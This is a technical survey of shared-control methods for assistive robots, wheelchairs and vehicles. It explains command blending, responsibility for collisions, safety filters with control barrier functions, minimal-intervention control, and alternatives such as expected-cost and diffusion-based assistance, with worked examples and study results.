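One player in the bubble game "stopped caring about accuracy" because the AI handled it. Assistance is partly meant to allow this. Some users of the robot arm in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) learned to push only as much as needed to indicate the right object, and finished sooner as a result. In a pilot test for *SARI* (2022), a disabled person who used robot arms daily had to steer for a smaller share of the time when the robot recognised a familiar task. But a person who steers less also practises less and may be less ready when the AI fails.

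Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, tested how drivers react when steering guidance stops. They had 32 people drive a simulator with several kinds of guidance, and switched it off without warning near the end of each drive. Continuous guidance kept the car closest to the centre of the lane, but losing it briefly disturbed people's steering. Guidance that acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre did not have this after-effect.

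In the same experiment, drivers with continuous guidance reacted faster on a secondary task than drivers with one of the systems that intervened only occasionally, which does not support the simple claim that more help means less attention. The drivers with continuous guidance may have had attention to spare, which is good if they use it to watch the road but bad if they look at a phone instead.

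Evidence on lost skill is much weaker. The experiments with robot arms described here mostly lasted between 10 and 90 minutes, which is too short for a skill to decay. Testing for skill loss would take months of everyday use followed by a test without assistance. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* notes that most studies of physically assistive robots test a single level of autonomy, so they cannot show how much help is too much.

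### Who caused the collision?

A machine under blended control can do something that neither the person nor the AI commanded, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. In the earlier wheelchair example, the person steers +20 degrees and the AI steers −20, so an equal blend sends the wheelchair straight ahead into a post that blocks headings from −10 to +10.

Researchers who study causation ask whether the harm would still have happened if one thing had been different. For the wheelchair, they could change several things:

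| What changes | Heading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Collision |
| The chair executes only the person's command | +20 | Safe |
| The chair executes only the AI's command | −20 | Safe |
| The person also steers left | −20 | Safe |
| The AI also proposes going right | +20 | Safe |
| The designer sets α to 0.1 | +16 | Safe |

Neither the person's command nor the AI's was a mistake in itself, but changing either one, or the rule for weighting them, would have prevented the collision.

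*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) uses this kind of reasoning to define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that party. In a 6–5 decision, each voter in the majority has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 decision, five others would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the wheelchair collision, the person, the AI and the designer's rule each score 1. These scores are not shares of a total, and here they do not help divide responsibility among the three.

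Judging a command only by its effect on the blend can also give perverse answers. If the AI had proposed +1 degree, which points at the post, the average with the person's +20 would have been +10.5 degrees and the chair would have missed. By this test, the AI should have aimed at the post. An investigator needs to consider both whether a command was reasonable by itself and how it changed the average.

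Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define blame as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected to bear, given what they knew. Suppose the user could not see the AI's plan and had good reason to be 90% sure that it would also go right. Their degree of blame is the 0.1 probability that it would not, multiplied by a responsibility of 1 in that case, which gives 0.1. A designer who fixed α at 0.5 for a chair that would meet obstacles with free space on both sides could have foreseen the problem much more easily. On this account, showing users the AI's plan increases both their control and their blame.

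The feedback loop complicates any such investigation. A user who has learned that the AI pulls left may steer to +45 degrees so that the chair goes to +12.5 and clears the post. If an investigator replays that command without the AI, the chair turns 45 degrees and may hit a wall, although the person would not have steered that way in an unassisted chair. For a fair replay, the investigator has to estimate what the person would have done without the AI. This requires at least a record of both original commands, α and the AI's inferred goal in every cycle, because many combinations of them could produce the same path.

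Users may also feel less responsible than they are under the causal analysis. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reviews experiments in which one person told another what to do, and concludes that people feel less agency and responsibility when they give instructions than when they act themselves. People whose commands only influence an AI may feel similarly, though those experiments involved two people.

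Observers tend to look for a human mistake. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a person and a computer shared the driving. When only one of them had made an error, people put more blame on that one. When both had, people blamed the machine less. The researchers warn that juries could therefore be too lenient toward faulty automation. In these scenarios one driver acted and the other could intervene, so at least one had always made an error. If averaging two safe commands causes a collision, neither command is an error, and observers can find fault only with the decision to average.

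## Can a safety check after the blend repair it?

A designer who wants to keep blending can add a check between the blend and the motors. This check, a safety filter, passes safe commands through unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. In every cycle it solves a small optimisation problem:

executed action = the safe action u with the smallest |u − requested action|²

If a wheelchair's speed limit is 1 metre per second and the blended command is 1.3, the filter executes 1. When a command consists of several numbers, the safe action closest to the blend can lie off the straight line between the person's command and the AI's, so the filter can produce actions that no AI weight α would.

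The hard part is deciding which actions are safe, because a command that does no harm now may leave the machine unable to stop a second later. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) defines the safe set as all situations from which some series of actions could avoid failure indefinitely. The simplest filter does nothing until the machine reaches the edge of this set, then takes over completely. Such takeovers can be jerky and startle the person, so many designers prefer a filter that intervenes earlier and more gently.

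### Slowing down before the edge

A control barrier function, h, measures how far the machine is from the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −k · h

where k is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A machine that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there, provided that it can always perform some action that satisfies the inequality.

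Suppose a wheelchair is driving toward a wall, and h is the remaining distance in metres. Driving at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the inequality becomes v ≤ k · h. Let k be 1 per second and let the user command 0.8 metres per second. At 2 metres from the wall the limit is 2 metres per second, so the filter does nothing. It starts to act at 0.8 metres. At 0.4 metres it has slowed the chair to 0.4 metres per second, and at 0.1 metres to 0.1 metres per second.

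A larger k makes the safety check intervene later and more sharply. With k = 4, the chair keeps its full speed until it is 20 centimetres from the wall, and must then slow down at 3.2 metres per second squared instead of 0.8. If the brakes can manage only 1.5, the chair cannot satisfy the inequality and the guarantee fails.

For machines that people control through acceleration, Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, use one constant for the remaining distance and another for the speed of approach. In the wall example, the constraint becomes

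acceleration toward the wall ≤ k₁ · h − k₂ · v

With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, a chair 1.5 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second has a limit of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it must already be braking. Small changes to these constants can alter the filter's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Zhang and Tron therefore let users replay a recorded drive and mark how strongly they would have liked the control to push back. Software then finds constants that fit those marks.

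In this system, the filter's safe command goes to the operator's hand control instead of the robot. The control pushes the operator's hand in proportion to the difference between the safe command and the operator's own, and the robot executes whatever the operator commands. The operator keeps authority, but safety is no longer guaranteed.

### Filtering the blend or the person's command

In the earlier steering example, a post blocks every heading from −10 to +10 degrees. The person steers +20 to pass it on the right, the AI proposes −20, and an equal blend gives 0. The nearest safe headings, just beyond −10 and +10, are equally close to 0, so the filter's choice between them is arbitrary. At α = 0.49 the blend is +0.4 and the filter sends the chair right. At α = 0.51 the blend is −0.4 and the filter sends it left. If α fluctuates around 0.5, the chair may swing from side to side as it approaches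 the post.

Both headings also take the chair past the post with almost no clearance. Widening the blocked range by 5 degrees on each side would add some clearance, but the new edges, −15 and +15, would still be equally close to 0.

The person's own command of +20 was safe, so a filter that receives only this command leaves it unchanged. The table compares the two designs for several commands from the person, with the AI always proposing −20.

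| Person's heading | α | Blend | Blend, then filter | Filter the person's command alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0.3 | +8 | just past +10 | +20 |
| +20 | 0.6 | −4 | just past −10 | +20 |
| +3 | 0.5 | −8.5 | just past −10 | just past +10 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −12 | −12 | either side |

Filtering the person's command alone keeps the chair on the side they chose, even when they misjudge the angle and steer at +3. Blending helps only in the last row, where the person steers straight at the post and the AI's proposal determines which side the chair takes. Averaging discards the person's choice of side, and the filter cannot recover it.

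A designer can also filter only the AI's contribution. In the example, a filter that can only lower α would reduce it from 0.5 to just under 0.25, and the chair would pass on the person's side. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) uses this kind of filter for an aircraft whose automation adds its command to the pilot's. Its constraints limit the pilot's workload, and switching the automation off always satisfies them. With obstacles, switching the AI off can cause a collision, because a person who is steering at a post needs more help from it.

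Uzun and Yildiz also warn that faulty assistance can corrupt the measurements used to limit it. If software sets the acceptable workload from the pilot's recent activity, bad assistance that makes the pilot work harder also raises the limit, so the software continues to allow it. They propose calculating the limit from a simulated pilot who flies the same task without help, and restricting how far the real aircraft may depart from that simulation. They tested this on a simulated F-16, with a mathematical model as the pilot and four kinds of severely unsafe assistance, and the limits no longer drifted.

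### A blended robot arm with a barrier

Guler and colleagues built the most direct test of "blend, then filter". Their system, BarrierIK, first averages the person's and the AI's targets for a robot's hand. A solver then looks for joint angles that bring the hand close to this average, a step called inverse kinematics, or IK. For each obstacle, h is the shortest distance to any part of the arm, minus a safety margin. The solver may use only joint movements that satisfy a barrier inequality on h, which protects the elbow and forearm as well as the hand.

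The study compared BarrierIK with two other versions of the solver, one that ignored obstacles and one that added a penalty for coming close to them. The penalty is a soft constraint, meaning the solver can still allow a collision if avoiding it would take the hand too far from its target.

In the first tests, all three solvers followed the same planned paths in simulation, 40 times for each task, with no person or blending involved. One path led through the four openings of a shelf-like frame and was designed to cut slightly into its edges. In the other task, the hand stayed near one spot while three cylinders moved back and forth around it. Joint jerk measures how abruptly the joints' acceleration changes.

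| Average per trial | Ignoring obstacles | Penalty | BarrierIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, shelf | 44.13 | 19.30 | 16.80 |
| Collisions, moving obstacles | 13.43 | 1.55 | 2.05 |
| Joint jerk, shelf (rad/s³) | 48.15 | 57.22 | 65.89 |
| Joint jerk, moving obstacles (rad/s³) | 45.55 | 33.62 | 54.47 |

When the obstacles moved, BarrierIK did not have fewer collisions than the penalty version, though results varied so much between trials that the difference of 0.5 means little. In both tasks its collisions were shorter and shallower, which Guler and colleagues consider the main benefit. However, the arm moved less smoothly.

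In theory, a barrier function prevents all collisions. But BarrierIK moves the arm in small steps, and its solver approximates the curved constraints with straight lines, so the arm can briefly cross the safety boundary between steps. BarrierIK also does not estimate how fast the obstacles are moving.

Ten people then used the system in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket in a cluttered scene. Each person made five attempts with each of the three solvers, both with and without blending. An attempt failed if it took more than three minutes or had more than five collisions.

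With the two solvers that lacked a hard safety constraint, blending tended to increase collisions. Blended control had fewer collisions when it used BarrierIK than when it used either of the other solvers, but collisions were lowest when BarrierIK filtered the person's commands without blending. Success rates were around 80% in most versions and lower when blending was combined with the penalty.

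Guler and colleagues do not claim that the differences in collisions between particular versions are statistically significant, because the study was so small. The study also cannot show that averaging caused the extra collisions, because some of the AI's proposals may have been unsafe before the software averaged them. The AI chose its targets using simple geometric rules about the cubes.

Participants preferred either the plain solver without blending or blending with BarrierIK. Blending with BarrierIK had the highest average combined score for workload, control, assistance and perceived safety, but no difference between any two versions was significant. The filter may make blending more acceptable, but this study gives no safety reason to blend before filtering.

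A test on a legged robot had a similarly modest result. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), the controller combined barrier constraints with an α of 0.3, which fell to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. Operators had to do less, and the robot's closest approach to the centre of an obstacle was 0.25 metres, compared with 0.16 metres under manual control, but there was no statistically significant improvement in safety.

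### Correcting the person as little as possible

Engineers call it minimal intervention when a machine departs from a person's command only as far as safety requires. Most of this work began with cars. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017) called their version "parallel autonomy" in *Safe Nonlinear Trajectory Generation for Parallel Autonomy with a Dynamic Vehicle Model* and compared it to a guardian angel that works in the background while a person drives.

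Their software plans about nine seconds ahead and updates the plan ten times a second. It looks for steering and acceleration close to the driver's current commands, while keeping the car on the road and the estimated probability of a collision below a threshold. Because the software does not predict what the driver will do later, the weight on the driver's input falls to a tenth of its initial value half a second into the plan. Goals such as staying near the middle of the lane shape the rest. These goals also produce gentle corrections before a situation becomes critical, so the intervention is not strictly minimal.

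Schwarting and colleagues tested the system in 100 random traffic scenarios in a simulator with a real steering wheel and pedals. They deliberately gave it dangerous inputs, and it prevented every crash. They measured intervention on a scale where 100% means reversing full commands in both steering and acceleration. In one example, intervention averaged 23% and peaked at 71% for an aggressive driver. For a calm driver in the same situation, it averaged 3% and never exceeded 16%.

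The method must still choose between left and right. The solver improves its current plan step by step, so it may settle on the best route past one side of an obstacle without considering the other. Any plan it finds is safe according to its model but may be further from the driver's command than necessary. The solver may also fail to find a plan.

*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. Its software describes the space around an obstacle as several overlapping safe regions, one for each side of the obstacle, and gives each region a yes-or-no variable. The solver must set at least one variable to yes, and it picks the combination that changes the user's command least. To ensure that a solution always exists, the software calculates in advance the situations from which the machine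 can stay safe despite disturbances up to a known size, and keeps the machine within them. This guarantee applies to machines with linear dynamics. Chaubey and colleagues report lower workload, more trust, a stronger sense of control and better performance in a simulated task with 66 participants.

### Filters in the hands of users

*Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) applied minimal intervention to users with no set goal. In each cycle, the computer simulates the outcomes of about 10,000 possible commands, discards any that end in failure, and executes the remaining command closest to the user's. If the user's command is safe, the change is too small to notice.

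Twenty people used the system to drive a simulated race car and balance a simulated two-wheeled robot, and were free to go wherever they liked. With both machines, they avoided failure significantly more often and for longer than without help. They strongly preferred having the help and did not find it frustrating.

The simulation assumes that the person will hold nearly the same command for the whole period it covers, so it rejects some commands that would have been safe because the person was about to correct them. If a driver turns in sharply, planning to straighten up a moment later, the car may turn less than they asked.

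In a larger study, *Safety with Agency*, Oh and colleagues had 83 people race a simulated car against an opponent. A neural network learned by trial and error to score how safe each action is in each situation. One group had a filter that allowed only actions that kept the safety score above a set fraction of its current value and, of those, chose the one closest to the driver's command. A second group had a last-moment filter that used the same network, and a third had no help.

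Drivers with the gradual filter left the track significantly less often than drivers without help. They felt more in control than drivers with the last-moment filter, and their cars moved more smoothly. The gradual filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but drivers accepted it more easily because it changed their commands by about 40% less on average.

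Collisions with the opponent did not differ significantly between the groups. Oh and colleagues had not trained the network to expect an opponent who tries to cause a crash, since a filter prepared for that would never let the driver overtake.

Evidence from real vehicles is still limited. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) reports a test in which a driver swerved to avoid a collision in a real steer-by-wire car. With the computer's help, the car turned more smoothly and did not overshoot. But the comparison run without help used a lookup table to replay the driver's earlier inputs, so the driver could not adapt to the lack of help.

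Neither Broad and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues compared their filters with a weighted average. Their results show that people accept minimal intervention and that it prevents failures. The evidence from direct comparison with blending comes mainly from the ten people who tried BarrierIK.

### Safe but stuck

A filter protects only against dangers that its software has information about. Schwarting and colleagues assume that the computer has data on the road, the fixed obstacles and the likely movements of other vehicles. If a wheelchair's sensors miss a glass door, the filter will let through a command to drive into it. Broad and colleagues added a hand-tuned margin around obstacles to allow for errors in their model, but a margin can't protect against an obstacle missing from the map.

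Filters can also bring a machine to a standstill. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction is told to go straight ahead at 1 metre per second, but a round post is directly in its way. A barrier function based on the distance to the post restricts only movement toward it, so the closest allowed command is to go in the same direction more slowly. The robot slows down and stops in front of the post. An equal blend of +20 and −20 produces the same straight-ahead command, so the filter would prevent a collision but leave the robot stuck. If the robot is 1 degree off centre, as seen from the middle of the post, it slides around the post, but at first at only about 2 centimetres per second.

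Such stuck points can also occur outside this example. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that these filters can guarantee safety without guaranteeing progress. For a single round obstacle and a controller that responds linearly to the machine's position, *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) states that at least one stuck point is unavoidable. At best, a designer can make that point unstable, so that the machine leaves it after the slightest disturbance. In one simulation, the original controller trapped every machine that started within a certain region, but after training, all of them reached the goal.

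A safe action can also be useless. *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2018) describes a simulated lunar lander whose safety software would make it hover if nobody gave commands. The software took over near obstacles. Elsewhere, it passed on the person's commands but blocked any that pointed against its own. Twenty people flew the lander across a boundary in 96.0% of attempts with this help and 38.5% without it. Successful flights took between 36% and 74% longer with help, depending on the course.

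People also change how they drive when a filter protects them. In the study with the race car and the balancing robot, some participants deliberately went to the edge of what was safe to see whether the computer would save them, but were much more cautious without help. Oh and colleagues warn that long use could make drivers dependent on the filter. The lander study found some evidence of the opposite effect over a short period. On the hardest course, people who had practised with the safety software later succeeded in 18% of attempts without it, while nobody who flew without it first succeeded.

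## What can replace averaging?

A safety filter cannot restore the person's choice of side once averaging has discarded it. Some designs keep that choice by giving the person's command to the AI before it chooses an action. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) compares blending to wiring in parallel, because the human and AI commands are produced separately and combined at the end. It compares this alternative, which it calls "policy shaping", to wiring in series, because the person's command feeds into the AI and only the AI's action reaches the robot. Other designs execute only one party's action at a time.

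### Scoring the options together

Probabilistic shared control scores every possible action on how good it is in the AI's model and how well it agrees with the person's input, then executes the highest-scoring one. Trautman derived the variance formula for blending from this method by restricting the AI to one option. Without that restriction, the AI keeps all its options until it has taken the person's input into account.

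In the steering example, a post blocks every heading from −10 to +10 degrees. Suppose the AI gives passing on the left, at −20, a weight of 0.6 and passing on the right, at +20, a weight of 0.4. Each option is a bell curve with a variance of 9. The agreement variance, which sets how far the machine may depart from the person's input, is 100. If the person steers to a heading h, the best score available on each side is

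score = weight · exp(−(h − option)²/(2 · (9 + 100)))

If the person steers to +20, the right-hand option scores 0.4 and the left-hand one scores 0.6 · exp(−1600/218) = 0.0004. The right-hand option's score is about 1,000 times higher, although the AI slightly preferred the left.

If the person steers to +8, straight at the post, the right is still favored by about 13 to 1. Applying the variance formula within that option alone gives (9 · 8 + 100 · 20)/109 = 19, so the chair passes on the person's side at a safe angle. An equal blend of +8 and −20 would give −6, and the chair would hit the post.

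| Person's heading | Executed heading |
|---|---|
| +60 | +23.3 |
| +20 | +20 |
| +8 | +19.0 |
| +2 | +18.5 |
| 0 | −18.3 |

One weakness, shown in the last two rows, is that the chair changes sides when the person's heading crosses +1.1 degrees, so a slight tremor there swings the executed heading by about 37 degrees. The boundary also moves with the AI's weights. If the AI gave the left a weight of 0.99, the chair would go left even when the person steered to +12 degrees.

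The first row shows a more serious problem. A person who steers to +60 degrees may want to turn into a side corridor, but the AI doesn't have that option, so the chair turns only 23 degrees. The method protects the person's choice among the options the AI knows about and overrides any other choice.

The same failure occurred with users. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song and colleagues tested a similar controller with 26 people, who used four arrow keys to steer a simulated robot past obstacles. They reached the goal in 97.3% of trials with no collisions and finished faster than without help, and 19 of the 26 liked this method best. In the other 2.7%, they used up their 100 allowed keyboard inputs before reaching the goal. Sometimes the software prevented them from going around an obstacle another way, and sometimes it trapped the robot near the wrong object. Song and colleagues attribute this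 to the training data, which came from a path-planning program instead of from people and lacked some of the routes that users wanted to take.

In another test of the controller, two monkeys steered a virtual robot through brain implants. They got around an obstacle to the target in 71.5% of trials with the controller's help and 42.0% without it. But whenever a command was about to cause a collision, the software took full control for three cycles, or 0.15 seconds, so some of the gain may come from these brief takeovers.

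Neither experiment included a weighted average. Ezeh and colleagues compared probabilistic shared control with blending in a wheelchair trial, and the two performed about equally well.

### Helping with every likely goal

Many blended controllers wait to help until they can predict the person's goal with confidence. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) argue in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that waiting is often unnecessary, because some movements help with every likely goal. For example, if a person may want any of three bites of food on a plate, the robot has to point the fork down and bring it to the plate whichever bite they choose.

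Their software estimates the probability of each goal from the person's inputs. For each action it could take, it works out the cost that would remain for each goal, such as the time still needed, and averages those costs:

expected cost = sum over all goals of P(goal) · remaining cost for that goal

The AI then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. An exact solution would also have to plan for everything the AI might learn about the goal later, which takes too much computing. Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut called hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the goal will become known right after the next step. This lets the software update its action 50 times a second. Because of the same assumption, the AI never moves the arm just to find out what the person wants.

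The robot adds the AI's velocity to the person's instead of averaging them. When the hand is far from every goal, each goal pulls it with a strength equal to that goal's probability. Suppose the hand is at the edge of a table, with cup B straight ahead and cup A 37 degrees to the right, and both are equally likely. If the AI can move the hand at 10 centimetres per second, the two pulls add up to 9 centimetres per second forward and 3 to the right, so the AI helps at almost full speed. A weighting rule based on goal probabilities would set α to 0 here and give no help.

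Moving between the two cups is a compromise, like the averages that cause trouble in blending, but it does no harm as long as the hand gets closer to both cups and the space between them is free. If the hand is exactly midway between two equally likely cups, the AI's pulls toward them cancel and the AI does nothing. The person can then move the hand at full speed, because the robot adds the AI's velocity to the person's. An equal blend with an AI heading for the wrong cup would stop the hand.

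Averaging costs is also safer in principle than averaging actions, because an action with a high cost for every goal also has a high average cost. Suppose a wheelchair user is equally likely to want a doorway on the left or one on the right. The table gives invented costs in seconds, with a collision counted as 100.

| Heading | Cost if the goal is on the left | Cost if the goal is on the right | Expected cost |
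|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Right | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Straight ahead, no post | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Straight ahead, into a post | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Going straight is the best choice until the person's goal becomes clearer, unless a post is in the way. The software then rejects that heading whatever the goal, but only if it penalizes collisions. In Javdani and colleagues' experiments, the penalties depended only on distance and the software followed the combined pull of the possible goals, so it could have driven a machine into a post midway between two of them.

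### Grasping and feeding with expected costs

Javdani and colleagues compared their expected-cost method with a standard blend in which α rose as the hand approached the nearest target. In the first study, ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. With the expected-cost method, they were significantly faster and moved the joysticks less.

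Participants did not like the new method more than blending. Their average answer was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method), though with ten people this was not significantly different from neutral. They felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant got faster with the new method after practice but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Those who preferred the new method let the robot do most of the work and nudged it toward the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the AI, which suggests that they wanted to approach the object differently.

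The second study used a harder task. People had to position a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controlled only two of the arm's six movements at a time. Javdani and colleagues analysed data from 22 able-bodied people, who each made five attempts under each of four conditions: no help, blending, the expected-cost method and full autonomy.

Blending did not significantly improve success, time or the number of switches between joystick modes in this task compared with no help. The software had to predict the goal before it could help, and it was confident enough to do so only 31% of the time. On average, 29.4 seconds passed before it first helped. By then people had usually turned the fork to point downward, which was the hardest part.

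With the expected-cost method, people succeeded significantly more often than with blending or no help, and they were faster. Eight of the 22 never had to switch modes. The group ranked the method above blending, although they again felt less in control. Full autonomy was fastest, but the system chose the bite, and people on average ranked it below no help.

These results are good evidence for helping early, but weaker evidence about averaging. The blend failed mainly because it waited for a confident prediction, and a blend that started by turning the fork downward might have done much better. When the camera misjudged a bite's position, the expected-cost method kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot against the person's corrections. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting this and reducing the assistance.

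The method did worse when obstacles and distracting objects surrounded the goal. Song and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline in the arrow-key study and added repulsive fields to avoid obstacles. This version pulled the robot toward objects near the real goal and sometimes held it there when the person wanted to drive past. The repulsive fields made the robot bounce in narrow passages, and people overcorrected. Only one of the 26 participants preferred this version.

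### Combining goals instead of commands

Jiang, Warnell and Stone's wheelchair software combines the user's and the AI's input into a goal point two metres from the chair, and a path planner steers the chair there. In the steering example, a user who steers to +20 degrees puts the point 68 centimetres to the right of straight ahead. The planner goes past the right side of the post, and no leftward command pulls the chair back.

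The outcome is less certain when the user steers at the post. Once the chair is close enough for the user's goal point to land on the post, the software has to move the point to one side, and which side could depend on a small error in its map. Averaging the user's goal point with one chosen by the AI would bring back the original problem, because the midpoint between a goal to the left of the post and one to the right may be on the post.

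*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* describes a related method for a robot that may have many goals. The software keeps a separate path to each goal, and each path acts like a spring that pulls the robot toward that goal from wherever the robot is. The robot follows the path to the goal its hand is pointing at, and the person's command pushes it off that path. When the person lets go, the spring pulls the robot back, or the robot switches to another path if its hand now points at a different goal. The software handled 100 goals at once without slowing down.

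Using a spring-like path removes the need to choose α, whose best value can vary with the situation. In a simulation with a virtual operator who steered away from an obstacle, the best fixed α was 0.1 with the obstacle in one place and 0.6 with it in another. With the spring-like path, the robot avoided the obstacle in both places. But designers still have to set the spring's strength, and a stronger spring gives the AI more influence, just as a higher α does.

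Eleven people then used the method to drive a simulated robot to one of several objects, and the target changed without warning. They did about as well as with ordinary remote control and often gave over 60% less input. Part of this saving was built into the test, because with the new method the software moved the robot forward by itself and the forward key did nothing.

### Moving the person's action toward an expert's

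Generative models can correct a person's actions without a list of goals. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The model learns to remove noise that has been added to recorded expert actions. Given pure noise, the trained model produces a plausible expert action for the current situation.

To assist a person, the software adds a limited amount of noise to their action, then has the network remove it. The noise blurs the action's details but leaves its general direction recognisable, so the network tends to turn the action into a nearby expert action. The method is called partial diffusion because the software adds only part of the noise used in training.

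In the steering example, suppose that experts always steer to about −20 or +20 degrees, and the person steers to +8. As a simplification, suppose also that the network moves the noisy heading to whichever of those two options is on the same side of zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the chair goes right about 95% of the time. If the standard deviation is 40 degrees, the chair goes left 42% of the time, because the noise is much larger than the person's 8-degree input.

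The amount of noise is therefore a setting much like α. The software leaves bad actions uncorrected if there is too little noise, and produces expert actions that ignore the person if there is too much. Yoneda and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity to the person and conformity to the experts. In their simulations, success rose with the amount of noise up to a point and then fell. In a task with two goals, half of the attempts at maximum noise ended at the wrong goal.

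The researchers tested the method on landing a simulated spacecraft, flying it to a point in the air, and putting a disk on one of two posts with a real robot arm. They never gave the software the target. The simulated pilots were experts whose actions the researchers corrupted by either replacing some with random actions or repeating earlier ones.

| Success rate | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
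| Landing, simulated pilot with random errors | 20.7% | 68.0% |
| Landing, simulated pilot with delays | 21.3% | 75.0% |
| Landing, 17 people | 1.8% | 32.4% |
| Flying to a point, 17 people | 17.1% | 34.7% |
| Disk on a post, 14 people | 89% | 100% |

People also rated the assistance as more helpful and trustworthy than direct control, without knowing which they were using. But they still crashed in 61% of assisted landings, so the results with simulated pilots were too optimistic. The method can also make a good operator worse, as in a simulated pushing task where it reduced an expert's success rate from 99.0% to 94.7%. It can assist only with actions that resemble those in the recordings.

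Diffusion is slow because the network removes the noise in many small steps. In *FlashBack*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to remove it all in one step. Their software treats the person's action as already noisy instead of adding noise to it, and a setting determines how noisy the action is assumed to be. On the landing task, computing an action took about 1 to 2 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 19 for partial diffusion.

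A simulated pilot who made random errors succeeded 26.0% of the time without help, 55.7% with partial diffusion and 85.0% with the one-step method. But when the pilot's commands were in the right direction but too weak, partial diffusion succeeded more often than the one-step method, 92.7% of the time against 80.3%. This may be because the one-step method moves an action to a nearby plausible one, and a weak command may already be close to an action that an expert would take in another situation. In a task that required inserting a plug with half a millimetre to spare, the one-step method succeeded, but partial diffusion never did with any of ten noise schedules. Sun and colleagues also built a version that predicts where the person's action would lead and gives the network that direction as an input. This version followed the person's intent over a wider range of noise settings, which makes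 the setting easier to choose.

*Assistron* applies a similar idea to a pretrained vision-language-action model. Song and colleagues could not use partial diffusion directly, because the model generates 32 numbers for each moment and only eight move the robot. A joystick supplies those eight, and filling in the other 24 with noise made the arm move erratically. Their software instead lets the model start from its own noise and nudges the action toward the person's command at every step of generation. This cut the arm's typical jerkiness by a factor of 6.7.

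The strength of each nudge depends on a variance that the designer assigns to the person's command. A small variance keeps the action close to the command, and a large one gives the model more influence. If the model's actions formed a single bell curve, the result would be an ordinary blend, with α equal to the command's variance divided by the sum of the command's and the model's variances. The method therefore replaces averaging with a choice between options only when the model produces more than one option.

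Seventeen novices used *Assistron* to tidy a table by opening a drawer and putting four objects in it or in containers. They gave the robot spoken instructions and corrected it with a joystick.

| | Model alone, with spoken instructions | Joystick alone | *Assistron* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 13.7% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| Average time | Over 7 minutes | 306 seconds | 325 seconds |

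People using *Assistron* had to steer or speak for only 56.5% of the time, or about 183 seconds. They reported significantly less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone, but also less trust, and they agreed less that the robot did what they wanted. Less skilled users benefited most. Small corrections were not enough when the model had misunderstood the task, for instance when the robot headed for the wrong place. Song and colleagues warn that a correction unlike anything the model would do may conflict with it. They suggest detecting such cases and returning full control to the person.

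### Giving one party control at a time

Takeover avoids bad averages by giving either the person or the AI full control at any moment. On Zhou and colleagues' robot arm, it did about as well as the best form of blending. But the command can jump when control switches. If a person is steering to +20 degrees and the AI that takes over steers to −20, the command jumps by 40 degrees. The party that takes over must also be ready. In George and colleagues' driving experiment, people noticed a dangerous error later with takeover than when they shared the wheel with the computer.

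A simple threshold can make this worse. If the AI takes over when its confidence exceeds 80%, and its confidence hovers around 80%, control may pass back and forth several times a second. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, address this by giving each switch a price. They model the person and the AI as players in a game with a common aim, to keep the total cost of driving and switching low. When the person is in control, the best strategy for both is to switch if

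expected cost with the AI + both parties' switching costs ≤ expected cost with the person

Suppose the expected cost of the rest of the drive is 10 with the person and 8 with the AI. If switching adds a cost of 0.5 for each party, the total with the AI is 9, and control should pass to it. If switching adds 1.5 for each party, the total is 11, and the person should keep driving. Switching back to the person also adds a cost, so control stays where it is while the two parties are about equally good.

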